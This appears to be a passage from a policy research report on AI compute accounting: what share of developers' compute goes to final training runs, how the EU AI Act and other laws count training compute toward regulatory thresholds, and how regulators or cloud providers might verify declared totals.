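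OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. The same method cannot estimate OpenAI's final-run share for 2025 or 2026 without an estimate of each model's training FLOP, and Epoch has little data on the training compute of closed frontier models released after early 2025.

### What Anthropic's filing adds

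Denain and Wu hoped that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide better data. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public.

Anthropic's draft prospectus provides a check on the press reports behind Epoch's figures. For 2025, Epoch gives $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for serving users, a total of $6.8 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of the prospectus that gives $7.3 billion for compute that year. The press total was about 7% too low, a small error compared with the uncertainty about final runs. This gives some reason to trust the similar reports about OpenAI, although it does not test the split between R&D and serving.

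Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimated the R&D part by subtraction. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion and free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 leaves about $1.2 billion out of $2.33 billion. The share for training, research and internal use therefore rose from about half to about two thirds, even as revenue grew fourteenfold.

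The $5.93 billion includes more than R&D compute. When an Anthropic engineer uses Claude to write ordinary business software, the chips are neither training a model nor serving a customer, so the subtraction counts that use together with research. Anthropic runs all workloads on one shared pool of chips and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

The accounting term "R&D" is even broader. R&D World reports that Anthropic's total R&D expense for the half-year was $9.74 billion, which includes costs other than compute, such as researchers' pay. Dividing the cost of a final run by that figure gives a share about 40% lower than dividing it by the $5.93 billion.

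Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that there is "no guarantee that any given training run will succeed" and that a run may last months and cost many millions of dollars. The warning does not give the number or cost of failed runs.

Spending can be a poor measure of how much computing a company did, as later figures show. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that compute and infrastructure cost the company $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. About $5 billion of this was for short-term compute, which Anthropic buys when demand exceeds the capacity it has booked in advance and which usually costs more per unit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links these purchases to the company's return to an operating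 loss.

If short-term compute cost 50% more than booked capacity, the $5 billion bought only what $3.3 billion would have under the older contracts. Spending for the quarter would then overstate the growth in computing by about a fifth. Prices also rose across the industry, and by May 2026 a GPU-hour cost about 30% more, according to Epoch. An analyst who still assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour would price the final runs at old rates but compare them with spending at new rates, and so understate the final-run share by about a quarter.

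Anthropic's contracts for future capacity are even larger. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The contracts fix how much Anthropic will pay, but it can decide later whether to use the chips to train models, run experiments or serve customers.

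Anthropic amended the statement several times in November. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the 2 November amendment, which added third-quarter results and filled in a blank table of contractual obligations. Neither the results nor the table separates research from training.

SpaceX, which develops the Grok models through its AI division, went public in June 2026. Its spending would be harder to interpret than Anthropic's, even with a detailed breakdown. It owns its main data centers, so much of the cost is construction and equipment that will last for years. It also rents part of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, which an estimate of SpaceX's R&D compute would have to exclude.

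OpenAI also filed for a listing in June 2026, but confidentially, so its accounts are not yet public. It has since postponed the listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

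## Which jobs the legal thresholds count

Final training runs took a minority of the compute in most of the project accounts and company estimates. How much of a developer's work a compute threshold covers therefore depends on how the law defines training compute. The EU's definition includes the final run and some of the work around it, but excludes most experiments.

Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026,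 *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### How the Commission reads "cumulative"

Article 51(2) does not define "cumulative". Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the cumulative total includes computation for any work meant to make the model more capable before it is deployed. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A hyperparameter sweep is also meant to produce a better model, so the recital alone could support counting nearly everything a developer does.

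The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is narrower. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to updating its parameters, but the annex lists kinds of work they need not count. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

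The guidelines also use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as one sign that a model is general-purpose. (Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had suggested 10^22.) For models below the systemic-risk level, "training compute" covers only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A developer may therefore have to count the compute used to generate synthetic data toward the 10^25 threshold, but not toward the 10^23 one.

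### What providers must count

Training itself (pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) is usually the largest item counted. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can roughly halve a run's duration without lowering its FLOP count.

Providers must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including the compute for samples they throw away. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

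This rule can add a lot to the compute counted. If the generator is as large as the model in training and the developer keeps one token in ten, each kept token takes 20 operations per parameter to generate (2 for each of the ten) and 6 to train on once. Generation then uses about 3.3 times as much compute as training.

The third item counted towards a model's total is the compute used to train any existing weights that go into it. This applies when developers merge or average the weights of several models, or start a new run from an old model's weights instead of from random numbers.

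### What providers may leave out

The annex gives six examples of compute that providers need not include:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- work that improves the model only through lessons learnt by humans;
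- training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing one;
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- repeating calculations in order to save memory, which some training systems do instead of storing intermediate results.

The exclusion for lessons learnt by humans removes most experiment compute from the count. The Commission's examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data. The annex does not name hyperparameter sweeps, ablations or scaling experiments, but they typically fit the exclusion because the team uses the losses to pick a learning rate or model size, then deletes the weights.

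The word "humans" could make the exclusion ambiguous as developers automate this work. If a program compares the runs in a sweep and sets the final run's learning rate, no person has learnt anything, and a strict reader could argue that the exclusion does not apply. The Commission more likely meant to distinguish knowledge from weights and data, in which case a sweep would stay outside the count whether a person or a program used its results.

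### Weights and data decide, not job type

An experiment counts toward the legal thresholds once the final model uses its weights or its private data, regardless of the experiment's label in the scheduler log.

The Allen Institute merged two fine-tuning runs for Olmo 3, so both count toward the threshold. If it had kept only the better one, the other would have been excluded as an experiment.

Moshi started from the weights of the text model Helium, so the compute that produced those weights would count towards Moshi's total. About 85% of Helium's compute went to other work, which would not count where Kyutai discarded the resulting weights. None of the compute used for µTransfer would count, because the method carries over only settings, not weights.

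Whether compute spent on data counts can depend on whether the developer publishes the data. Olmo 3 is far below 10^25 FLOP, but it shows how large the difference can be. Only its final runs count if the data is public, and they used 16% of the project's energy. The counted share would have been about 32% if its developer had kept all the data private.

The exclusions can leave out a large amount of compute when one model is distilled from another. Suppose a developer collects 13 million answers, the number of exchanges in Anthropic's complaint about MiniMax, at 2,000 tokens each from a parent model with 200 billion active parameters. Generating them takes about 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold. Training the parent model may have taken more than 10^25 FLOP, but none of that counts towards the new model, even though the new model learns from the parent's answers.

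If the original provider keeps training a model after release, the European Commission regards it as the same model, and the provider must keep tracking its total training compute. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's published answers to common questions. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

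### Crashed and abandoned runs

The annex does not mention crashes, restarts or aborted runs, so providers have to apply the general rule.

When a run crashes and resumes from its last checkpoint, all training up to that checkpoint counts because it shaped the weights. The steps between the checkpoint and the crash are harder to classify, because the chips carried out those calculations but the updates were lost and the run had to repeat them. The hardware formula includes this lost work unless the developer subtracts it, while the 6PD formula leaves it out if D counts each token only once. When little work is lost, whether to count it matters only for a model close to the threshold.

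An abandoned run can involve far more compute. Suppose a team stops a pre-training run after 5 × 10^24 FLOP and starts again from random weights. The abandoned run probably does not count, because the final model does not build on its weights, even if the team learned from it. If the team instead goes back to a checkpoint saved at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and continues from there with better data, the first 3 × 10^24 count and the other 2 × 10^24 do not. Erben and colleagues, whose study preceded the final guidelines, also exclude "discarded branches", which they regard as contributions to the field's general progress, much like earlier published research.

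This treatment of runs is somewhat inconsistent with the treatment of data. A developer that generates ten samples and keeps one must count all ten, but a developer that trains ten models and keeps one apparently counts only the one it keeps. There is a reason for this difference in an ordinary sweep, because the losing runs show which settings work. But sometimes a team trains the same model several times with different random seeds and keeps the best result. It then learns very little from the losing runs, which makes them much like discarded samples. The annex does not specify whether these runs count.

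A run that is later abandoned may also trigger a duty to notify the Commission. The Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins, because they have to plan and reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, before knowing whether the run will succeed.

### A worked count

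The following invented project shows how the rule works. All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

| Job | Compute | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 2 | 2 |
| Training a reward model | 0.2 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sweeps, ablations and other experiments | 40 | 0 |
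| **Total** | **51.7** | **11** |

The legally counted compute totals 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just over the threshold and 21% of all the compute. The final training run alone is 17%, because generating synthetic data counts toward the threshold but is not part of that run.

The project could end up on either side of the line without any change in the amount of calculation.

| Change to the project | Counted total |
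|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| The developer uses only synthetic data that it has made public | 9 |
| Pre-training starts from the weights of an experiment that took 3 units | 14 |
| Both of these changes | 12 |

The developer uses 51.7 units in every row. Starting from an experiment's weights adds 3 of the 40 experimental units to the count. A developer that did this late in a project could cross the threshold because of work it had logged as research months earlier.

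Measurement error matters as much as these choices. The European Commission accepts any method of estimation if the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8.5 units could therefore have a true total of up to 11.05. A true total of 13 could be reported as 10, which would not trigger the duties, while a total only slightly above 7 could be reported as just over 10, which would. Two honest providers with identical models could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the duties apply if the true total is between about 7 and 13 units.

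A provider must report its best estimate and document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. It cannot calculate 1.1 × 10^25 and then use the 30% margin to report a lower figure. If the estimate triggers a notification, the provider states it to two significant figures, as in this example.

Crossing the threshold creates a presumption, which the provider can try to rebut. It may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using benchmark results or forecasts from scaling experiments as evidence. The Commission will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold, so a model just above it would have a stronger case than one far above it. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

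### The experts' alternative

Erben and colleagues proposed a different test. By default, it counts all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates in the deployed model. In doubtful cases, computation counts if it either updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. Finding each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11, or 540 times less. The games were useful for training because they matched the program's current ability. The experts would count the compute used to generate them, and leaving it out would omit more than 99% of the total. The same reasoning applies to the attempts a language model writes during reinforcement learning. The Commission's rule probably covers those attempts too, as private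 synthetic data.

The two approaches differ on whether to count the compute used to produce reusable data. The experts' test excludes it, because a stored set of questions and answers can train many models. If the synthetic data in the invented project is reusable, excluding its 2 units of compute lowers the total from 11 to 9, which takes the model from above the threshold to below it.

The experts would also excuse developers from detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute. These techniques would be left out of the total unless the authority asked for a particular one to be counted. In the invented project, reinforcement learning accounts for 1 of the 9 units, or 11%, so leaving it out would lower the count again, to 8.

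The experts defend the exemption on the grounds that thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, so an error of 20% is small. That is reasonable for a model at 2 or 50 units, but a true total of 12 could drop below a threshold of 10. The exemption does remove a lot of paperwork on trivial amounts of compute. For Tülu 405B, an Allen Institute model, one stage of preference optimisation took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model's training, so counting it would almost never change whether a model crosses the threshold. The experts add that techniques that use this little compute can still greatly improve particular capabilities, which no method of counting FLOP would capture.

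The experts and the Commission's annex treat distillation similarly. Neither counts the compute used to train a frozen parent model. The experts would explicitly count the compute the parent uses to produce detailed answers for the new model to imitate. The annex does not mention this compute, but its synthetic data rule should cover it if the answers are private. The two disagree more clearly about pairs of models that train each other, as in some image generators. The experts would count the training of both models, whereas the annex excludes auxiliary models.

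The Commission's count and the experts' count differ most when a developer reuses weights. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's rule adds up the compute used to train all the weights, which gives 10^26 FLOP. The experts would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because joining existing models does not make the result ten times as capable. They acknowledge that a developer could then hide compute in many slightly smaller models. They have seen no evidence of this, but the Commission's rule has the advantage of not creating that incentive.

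### The dispute over synthetic data

Both the experts and industry objected to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to drop the requirement. It argued that this compute is not directly connected to the data that ends up in the final training mixture. It added that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and cannot technically isolate the compute used to generate the part they keep.

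The final guidelines avoid much of that problem by counting discarded samples. A developer needs only the total compute for the generation job, which it can estimate from the generator's size and the number of tokens, and does not have to trace each surviving document back to the chips that produced it. The Olmo 3 team recorded its data generation separately, which suggests that such tracking is feasible, at least for a developer that generates the data itself.

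This solution can make the count far too high. If a developer generates a trillion tokens and a filter keeps 1%, the compute for the whole trillion counts. If the filter keeps nothing, the developer can call the work a failed experiment and count none of it. Keeping a handful of documents could add the entire job to the total. The annex sets no minimum for how much must be kept, so whether a job that keeps very little is a success or a failure depends on how the developer describes it.

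Erben and colleagues raise a different objection, about fairness. A developer that buys human-written data counts no compute for producing it, while one that buys synthetic data from another company may not know how much compute went into it. For example, UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, came from 17 models, many of them closed, with undisclosed compute. The experts think the law should treat companies the same whether they make such data or buy it.

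This objection has some force, but excluding all reusable data would encourage developers to move work out of the training loop and into a separate data job. The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning depend on its state at the time, but a developer can save them, filter them and use them to fine-tune another model, so they become a reusable dataset. The experts also acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. A complete exclusion would be hard to reconcile with that text, while the Commission's exemption for public data is a smaller departure from it.

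The industry submission also warned that a cumulative total could discourage small safety improvements to a model just below the threshold. If the invented developer published its data and had a total of 9 units, 1.1 units of safety training would bring it to 10.1, above the threshold. An exemption for safety work would remove this disincentive, but Erben and colleagues advise against one because the same techniques often make a model safer and more capable.

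### Models that stay inside the company

Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from its definition of a general-purpose model. Training a large experimental model therefore does not by itself impose the full duties, even if the model's own training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

This protection has limits because, according to the European Commission, a company can place a model on the market by using it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. An unreleased model used only for ablations probably counts as research. If the company starts using it to run a service for customers, the company may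 have to count the model's training compute separately.

### Possible changes in 2026

Pressure to change the EU rule has focused more on the size of the threshold than on which jobs count toward it. Erben and colleagues and the industry submission both recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

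The guidelines described here may have changed since the European Commission published them on 18 July 2025. A bulletin of 30 July 2026 from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) refers to guidelines on general-purpose AI published on 18 July 2026, though it probably has the wrong year. If it does refer to a revision, the exclusions are the part to check first, because the Commission said those might change as technology evolves.

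### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. As enacted, it counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. Like the EU rule, it adds up compute across successive versions of a model's weights. But the definition has no list of exclusions and does not mention synthetic data, evaluation or experiments. An ordinary sweep probably does not count, because it is hard to describe as either the original run or a modification of an earlier model.

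Counting synthetic data could also put a model over California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If every job in the invented project were ten times as large, pre-training and reinforcement learning would together take 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and generating the private synthetic data would take another 2 × 10^25. The model would pass the threshold only if the compute used to generate the data counted.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if their compute cost more than $100 million, and it defined that cost by the final training run. It also covered models distilled from such a model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. A distilled model could therefore fall under the law because of its parent, which the EU's count ignores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring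 it closer to California's law, so the amended definition may differ from the June text.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, bases its safety duties on cumulative training compute, and the decree under the act sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The EU also uses the term "cumulative", but the word alone does not show whether a developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train the weights it reuses.

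The table compares the EU guidelines with the experts' proposal and California's law as enacted. "Probably" means that the text does not name the job, so the entry is based on an interpretation of the general rule.

| Job | EU guidelines | Experts' proposal | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
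| Private, reusable synthetic data | Counted, with discarded samples | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Public synthetic data | Not required | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Sweeps, ablations and scaling experiments, weights discarded | Probably not required | Not counted | Probably not counted |
| An experiment whose weights the final model reuses | Counted | Counted, but only the largest component in some cases | Unclear |
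| Work kept after a restart | Probably counted | Counted | Probably counted |
| An abandoned run, weights discarded | Probably not required | Not counted | Probably not counted |
| Training a distillation parent | Not required | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Not required | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Evaluation | Not required | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Debugging | Probably not required | Not counted | Probably not counted |

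## Whether outsiders can check the count

A developer knows which of its jobs produced a released model, but regulators and the cloud companies that rent out the chips usually do not. An outsider might want to confirm the total a developer has declared, find a large run that nobody declared, or work out how a cluster's use was divided among final runs, sweeps, ablations and other jobs.

EU law gives the most support for confirming a declared total. A provider whose model will pass 10^25 FLOP must give the Commission evidence of this. Every provider of a general-purpose model must also document its training compute, training time and energy use, and the Commission can request those documents. A provider that hides a run above the threshold breaks the duty to notify, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission obtain records from cloud companies. The Act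 does not require anyone to break down a cluster's use by job type. But a provider must leave its experiments out of the declared total, so a regulator checking that total needs to know that nothing else was left out.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them.

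### Comparing two estimates

The simplest check is to calculate training compute with both the hardware formula and the model formula, 6PD, and compare the results. A mistake in the inputs to either formula should make the results differ.

Across the 23 models that Erben and colleagues compared, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Some pairs of estimates made in good faith are therefore much further apart, and earlier work that the study cites found gaps of up to a factor of 2. The comparison covers only models whose developers published enough for both calculations, and the gap might differ for more secretive developers.

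The study recommends that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other gives 11.2 × 10^24, the geometric mean is about 9.5 × 10^24. This determines which side of the threshold the model falls on, but it does not show which estimate was right.

The comparison is better at catching large errors than small ones. A twofold gap proves little, and Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a provider has broken the rules. A provider that understated one estimate by a factor of 3 could therefore pass.

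Utilisation is the least certain part of an outsider's estimate. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 30 days. At full speed they would perform 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, the total is between 0.8 and 2.5 × 10^25, so the same chips and dates could put the model on either side of the threshold.

The regulator therefore needs the developer's utilisation figure, which may not be independent of the other estimate. A common way to calculate utilisation is to multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, taken from the model formula, and divide by the chips' peak rate. Putting this utilisation into the hardware formula gives 6PD again, even if the developer has misstated P or D. The two estimates then agree by construction, so their agreement is not evidence that either is correct.

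Electricity use provides a third estimate. The 16,000 chips in the example run for 11.5 million GPU-hours, and at 700 watts each they would use about 8 gigawatt-hours. A developer that declared that much electricity but half as many GPU-hours would need to explain the mismatch. But the developer usually supplies the energy figure too, so this check makes a false account harder to keep consistent but does not replace inspecting the machines.

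### Why hardware records give a ceiling

A cluster's hardware records include the sweeps, abandoned runs and evaluation that the EU count mostly leaves out. In the previous section's hypothetical project, complete hardware records would show 51.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while the legal count was 11 × 10^24 FLOP.

Such a ceiling can show that a developer stayed below a compute threshold, but not that it crossed one. If all of a company's machines together performed 6 × 10^24 FLOP, no model trained entirely on them passed 10^25. A total above 10^25 is ambiguous because it may include development runs. Olmo 3's development and final runs together took 5.6 times as much compute as the final runs alone. A developer with the same ratio could use 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP before its final runs reached the threshold.

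Erben and colleagues note that monitoring tools cannot divide a GPU's utilisation between two programs that share it, so a developer might have to run counted and uncounted work on separate chips. Detailed logs are unwieldy at large scale. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so they suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole run instead of a log for every chip.

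The ceiling can also be too low if the records leave out a machine that contributed, such as the supercomputer that generated Olmo 3's synthetic data. The EU count includes the training of any older weights that a new model builds on, so the ceiling is reliable only if it also covers the machines used for that training, which another company may have done years earlier.

Cloud companies could supply some of these records independently of the developer. They know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can multiply those figures by the chips' peak rate and an assumed utilisation to get a *compute budget*. Measurements of data traffic between chips can refine that budget, but the result is still an upper limit on the size of any one training run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey, lists as an open question whether provider data can reliably show that a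 run exceeds a threshold.

About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, which limits the Commission's reach. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for records and submits them as evidence. The records are weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm.

### Finding an undeclared run

A regulator looking for an unreported run first has to know who could have carried it out. Cloud companies could check the identity of large customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. A US executive order required American cloud companies to do this for foreign customers who trained highly capable models, until the government revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold,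 without looking at code or data. A customer that rents from several companies would look smaller to each, so someone would have to combine the totals. Chip-hours spent on experiments would also count toward the warnings as much as those spent on final runs.

A public register of large clusters would cover companies that own their chips. The same US order required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A cluster a tenth as large takes 29 days, which is shorter than a typical large training run. A register meant to find models above the EU threshold would therefore have to include much smaller clusters than the US order did.

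Epoch AI located the facilities that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). It looked only for large, visible sites, so a determined search could find more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the chips to their owners, but this does not show where a chip is or what it is used for. Satellite images reliably show facilities above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power about 10,000 H100s. A cluster half that size might go unnoticed and still pass 10^25 FLOP in about two months.

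Electricity use might reveal a large training run inside a known facility. During training, chips alternate between heavy calculation and exchanging results, roughly once a second, and a fast enough meter can detect this rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this on simulated power readings. When the operator was not hiding anything, their method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a training run. At that rate, a regulator who checked each of the day's 288 five-minute periods separately would get about three false alarms daily. The method has not yet been tested on readings from a real facility with many GPUs.

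A regulator can roughly estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, without access to the hardware, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. A model that scores much higher than its declared compute would suggest is worth examining, though the score may have an innocent explanation. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. A model distilled from a stronger one can also score well with little training of its own, and the EU count excludes the stronger model's training. The method doesn't work for models that outsiders can't test.

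An employee can explain what a run was for, which meters and benchmarks cannot show. The EU's whistleblower directive applies, through the AI Act, to people who report breaches of the Act, and Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for staff at both AI developers and cloud companies. Such reports depend on someone noticing a problem and choosing to report it, so they cannot serve as a routine audit.

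Engineers have also proposed chips that securely count their own operations. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and another 4 years before enough would be in use. These chips would make the hardware total more trustworthy, but they would still need some way to identify which operations belonged to an experiment.

### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud company can learn a good deal about a job without reading the customer's code. Its billing records show the number and type of chips, how long the customer had them, and whether a fast network connected them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that a customer with many connected accelerators is much more likely than other customers to be training a large model. More detailed monitoring also covers network traffic, memory use, temperature and power.

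Researchers have trained programs to recognise workloads from such readings and report high accuracy. The meaning of that accuracy depends on which categories the programs had to tell apart.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides readings from 3,430 jobs on a university cluster. Each sample covers about a minute of one GPU's activity, recorded by seven sensors. The task is to identify which of 26 types of neural network the job was training. The best of the initial methods was right 93.0% of the time on readings from the middle of a job, but only about 83% of the time on readings from the first minute, possibly because many jobs begin with similar steps such as loading data. Jobs that used several GPUs supplied several samples. If samples from one job appeared in both the training and test data, the scores would be somewhat too high.

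Ansari cites programs that were trained on the same cluster's data and identified AI training with 95% accuracy. The challenge results do not support that description, because every labelled job was a training job. The results show that a program can tell one kind of network from another, such as an image classifier from a language model. Two runs of the same network with different learning rates would have the same label.

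Later studies separated training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that NVIDIA chips already report, read once a second. For ordinary workloads on nine GPU models, their program was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and mistook 3.1% of other jobs for training. It was less accurate on types of chip it had not seen. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the researchers trained the program on one data center GPU and tested it on another, but often fell below 50% when they trained it on consumer GPUs and tested it on data center models.

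The study's 1,404 runs were also tiny, taking about 117 GPU-hours altogether, or an average of five GPU-minutes each. From these runs, the program learned to recognise the physical pattern of training, but not to tell whether a developer would release the result.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electric current entering a single H200 GPU ten million times a second. From five seconds of readings, their program separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, the step that changes the model's weights, because it has an unusual power pattern and does not occur in inference.

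All of these accuracy figures are for ordinary workloads, and deliberate misreporting would make any outside check less reliable.

### An ablation and a small product

Two hypothetical jobs show the limits of these signals. Each trains a 3-billion-parameter model on 80 H100s for 75 hours. One is an ablation that tests a new mixture of training data, and the other produces a model the company will sell for use on phones. Their network traffic and power use follow the same pattern, and both run thousands of optimizer updates.

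Both jobs would fall into the same category under the definitions used in research so far. Gargiulo and Kulp used "training" for both full fine-tuning and a method that trains only a small set of added weights. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the label to any five-second recording that contains one complete optimizer step. Neither definition depends on the purpose of the run.

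More sensitive instruments would not solve this, because the same run could be either type of job, depending on what the team later does with the model. If a team decides weeks after an ablation run to release the resulting model, no measurement taken during the run could have recorded that decision.

The surrounding jobs offer clues. Twenty-five runs of the same size in one month look like a set of experiments, while a single run followed by heavy inference looks more like a product. The study of the Vector Institute's cluster used such repetition to find likely sweeps, but its data also included job names and exact submission times. A company that rents out whole servers may have neither. Even a clear pattern shows only that the group was experimental, not whether one of the runs later became a product. To find out, the cloud company would have to trace the weights from the training job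 to the service that used them, which the customer may run somewhere else.

A large run is easier to recognise. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the number of chips, steady use near their peak rate and particular communication patterns as possible signs of training at the largest scale, though an abandoned full-size run would show them too.

The facility-meter method was not designed to divide up the compute of a cluster that used most of it for hundreds of sweeps and ablations. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, one dominant workload had 90% of the peak power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the other 10%. The small jobs were present whether or not the dominant workload was training, so the method learned to treat them as background.

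Confusing a small ablation with a small product matters little for the present EU threshold, because each 3-billion-parameter job takes about 9 × 10^21 FLOP at 40% utilisation, less than a thousandth of the threshold. It would matter much more to a regulator trying to measure a company's final-run share or enforce a rule that counted experiments.

### Assigning a shared sweep

A rule that counted experiments toward each model's compute would also have to decide which model each experiment belonged to. A sweep may help with several models or with none, and better monitoring would not settle where to count its compute. Erben and colleagues come closest to a rule for this. When a developer merges models that share a base, Erben and colleagues would count the base's compute once and add the compute unique to each model. That prevents double counting within one merged model, but it does not show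 how to divide an experiment among several separate models.

Suppose a company carries out a sweep of 60 equal runs that takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP in total. It then trains three models, A, B and C, whose final runs take 8.5 × 10^24, 6 × 10^24 and 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP. According to the company's researchers, A drew on the results of 10 runs in the sweep, B on 45 and C on 5.

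| How the sweep is assigned | A | B | C | Total | Models above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 10.5 | 8 | 2.5 | 21 | A |
| By use | 9.5 | 10.5 | 1 | 21 | B |
| In full to every model | 14.5 | 12 | 6.5 | 33 | A and B |
| To the company as a whole | 8.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 21, including the sweep | None |

The company did the same work in every row, yet the method of assignment determines which models are above the threshold.

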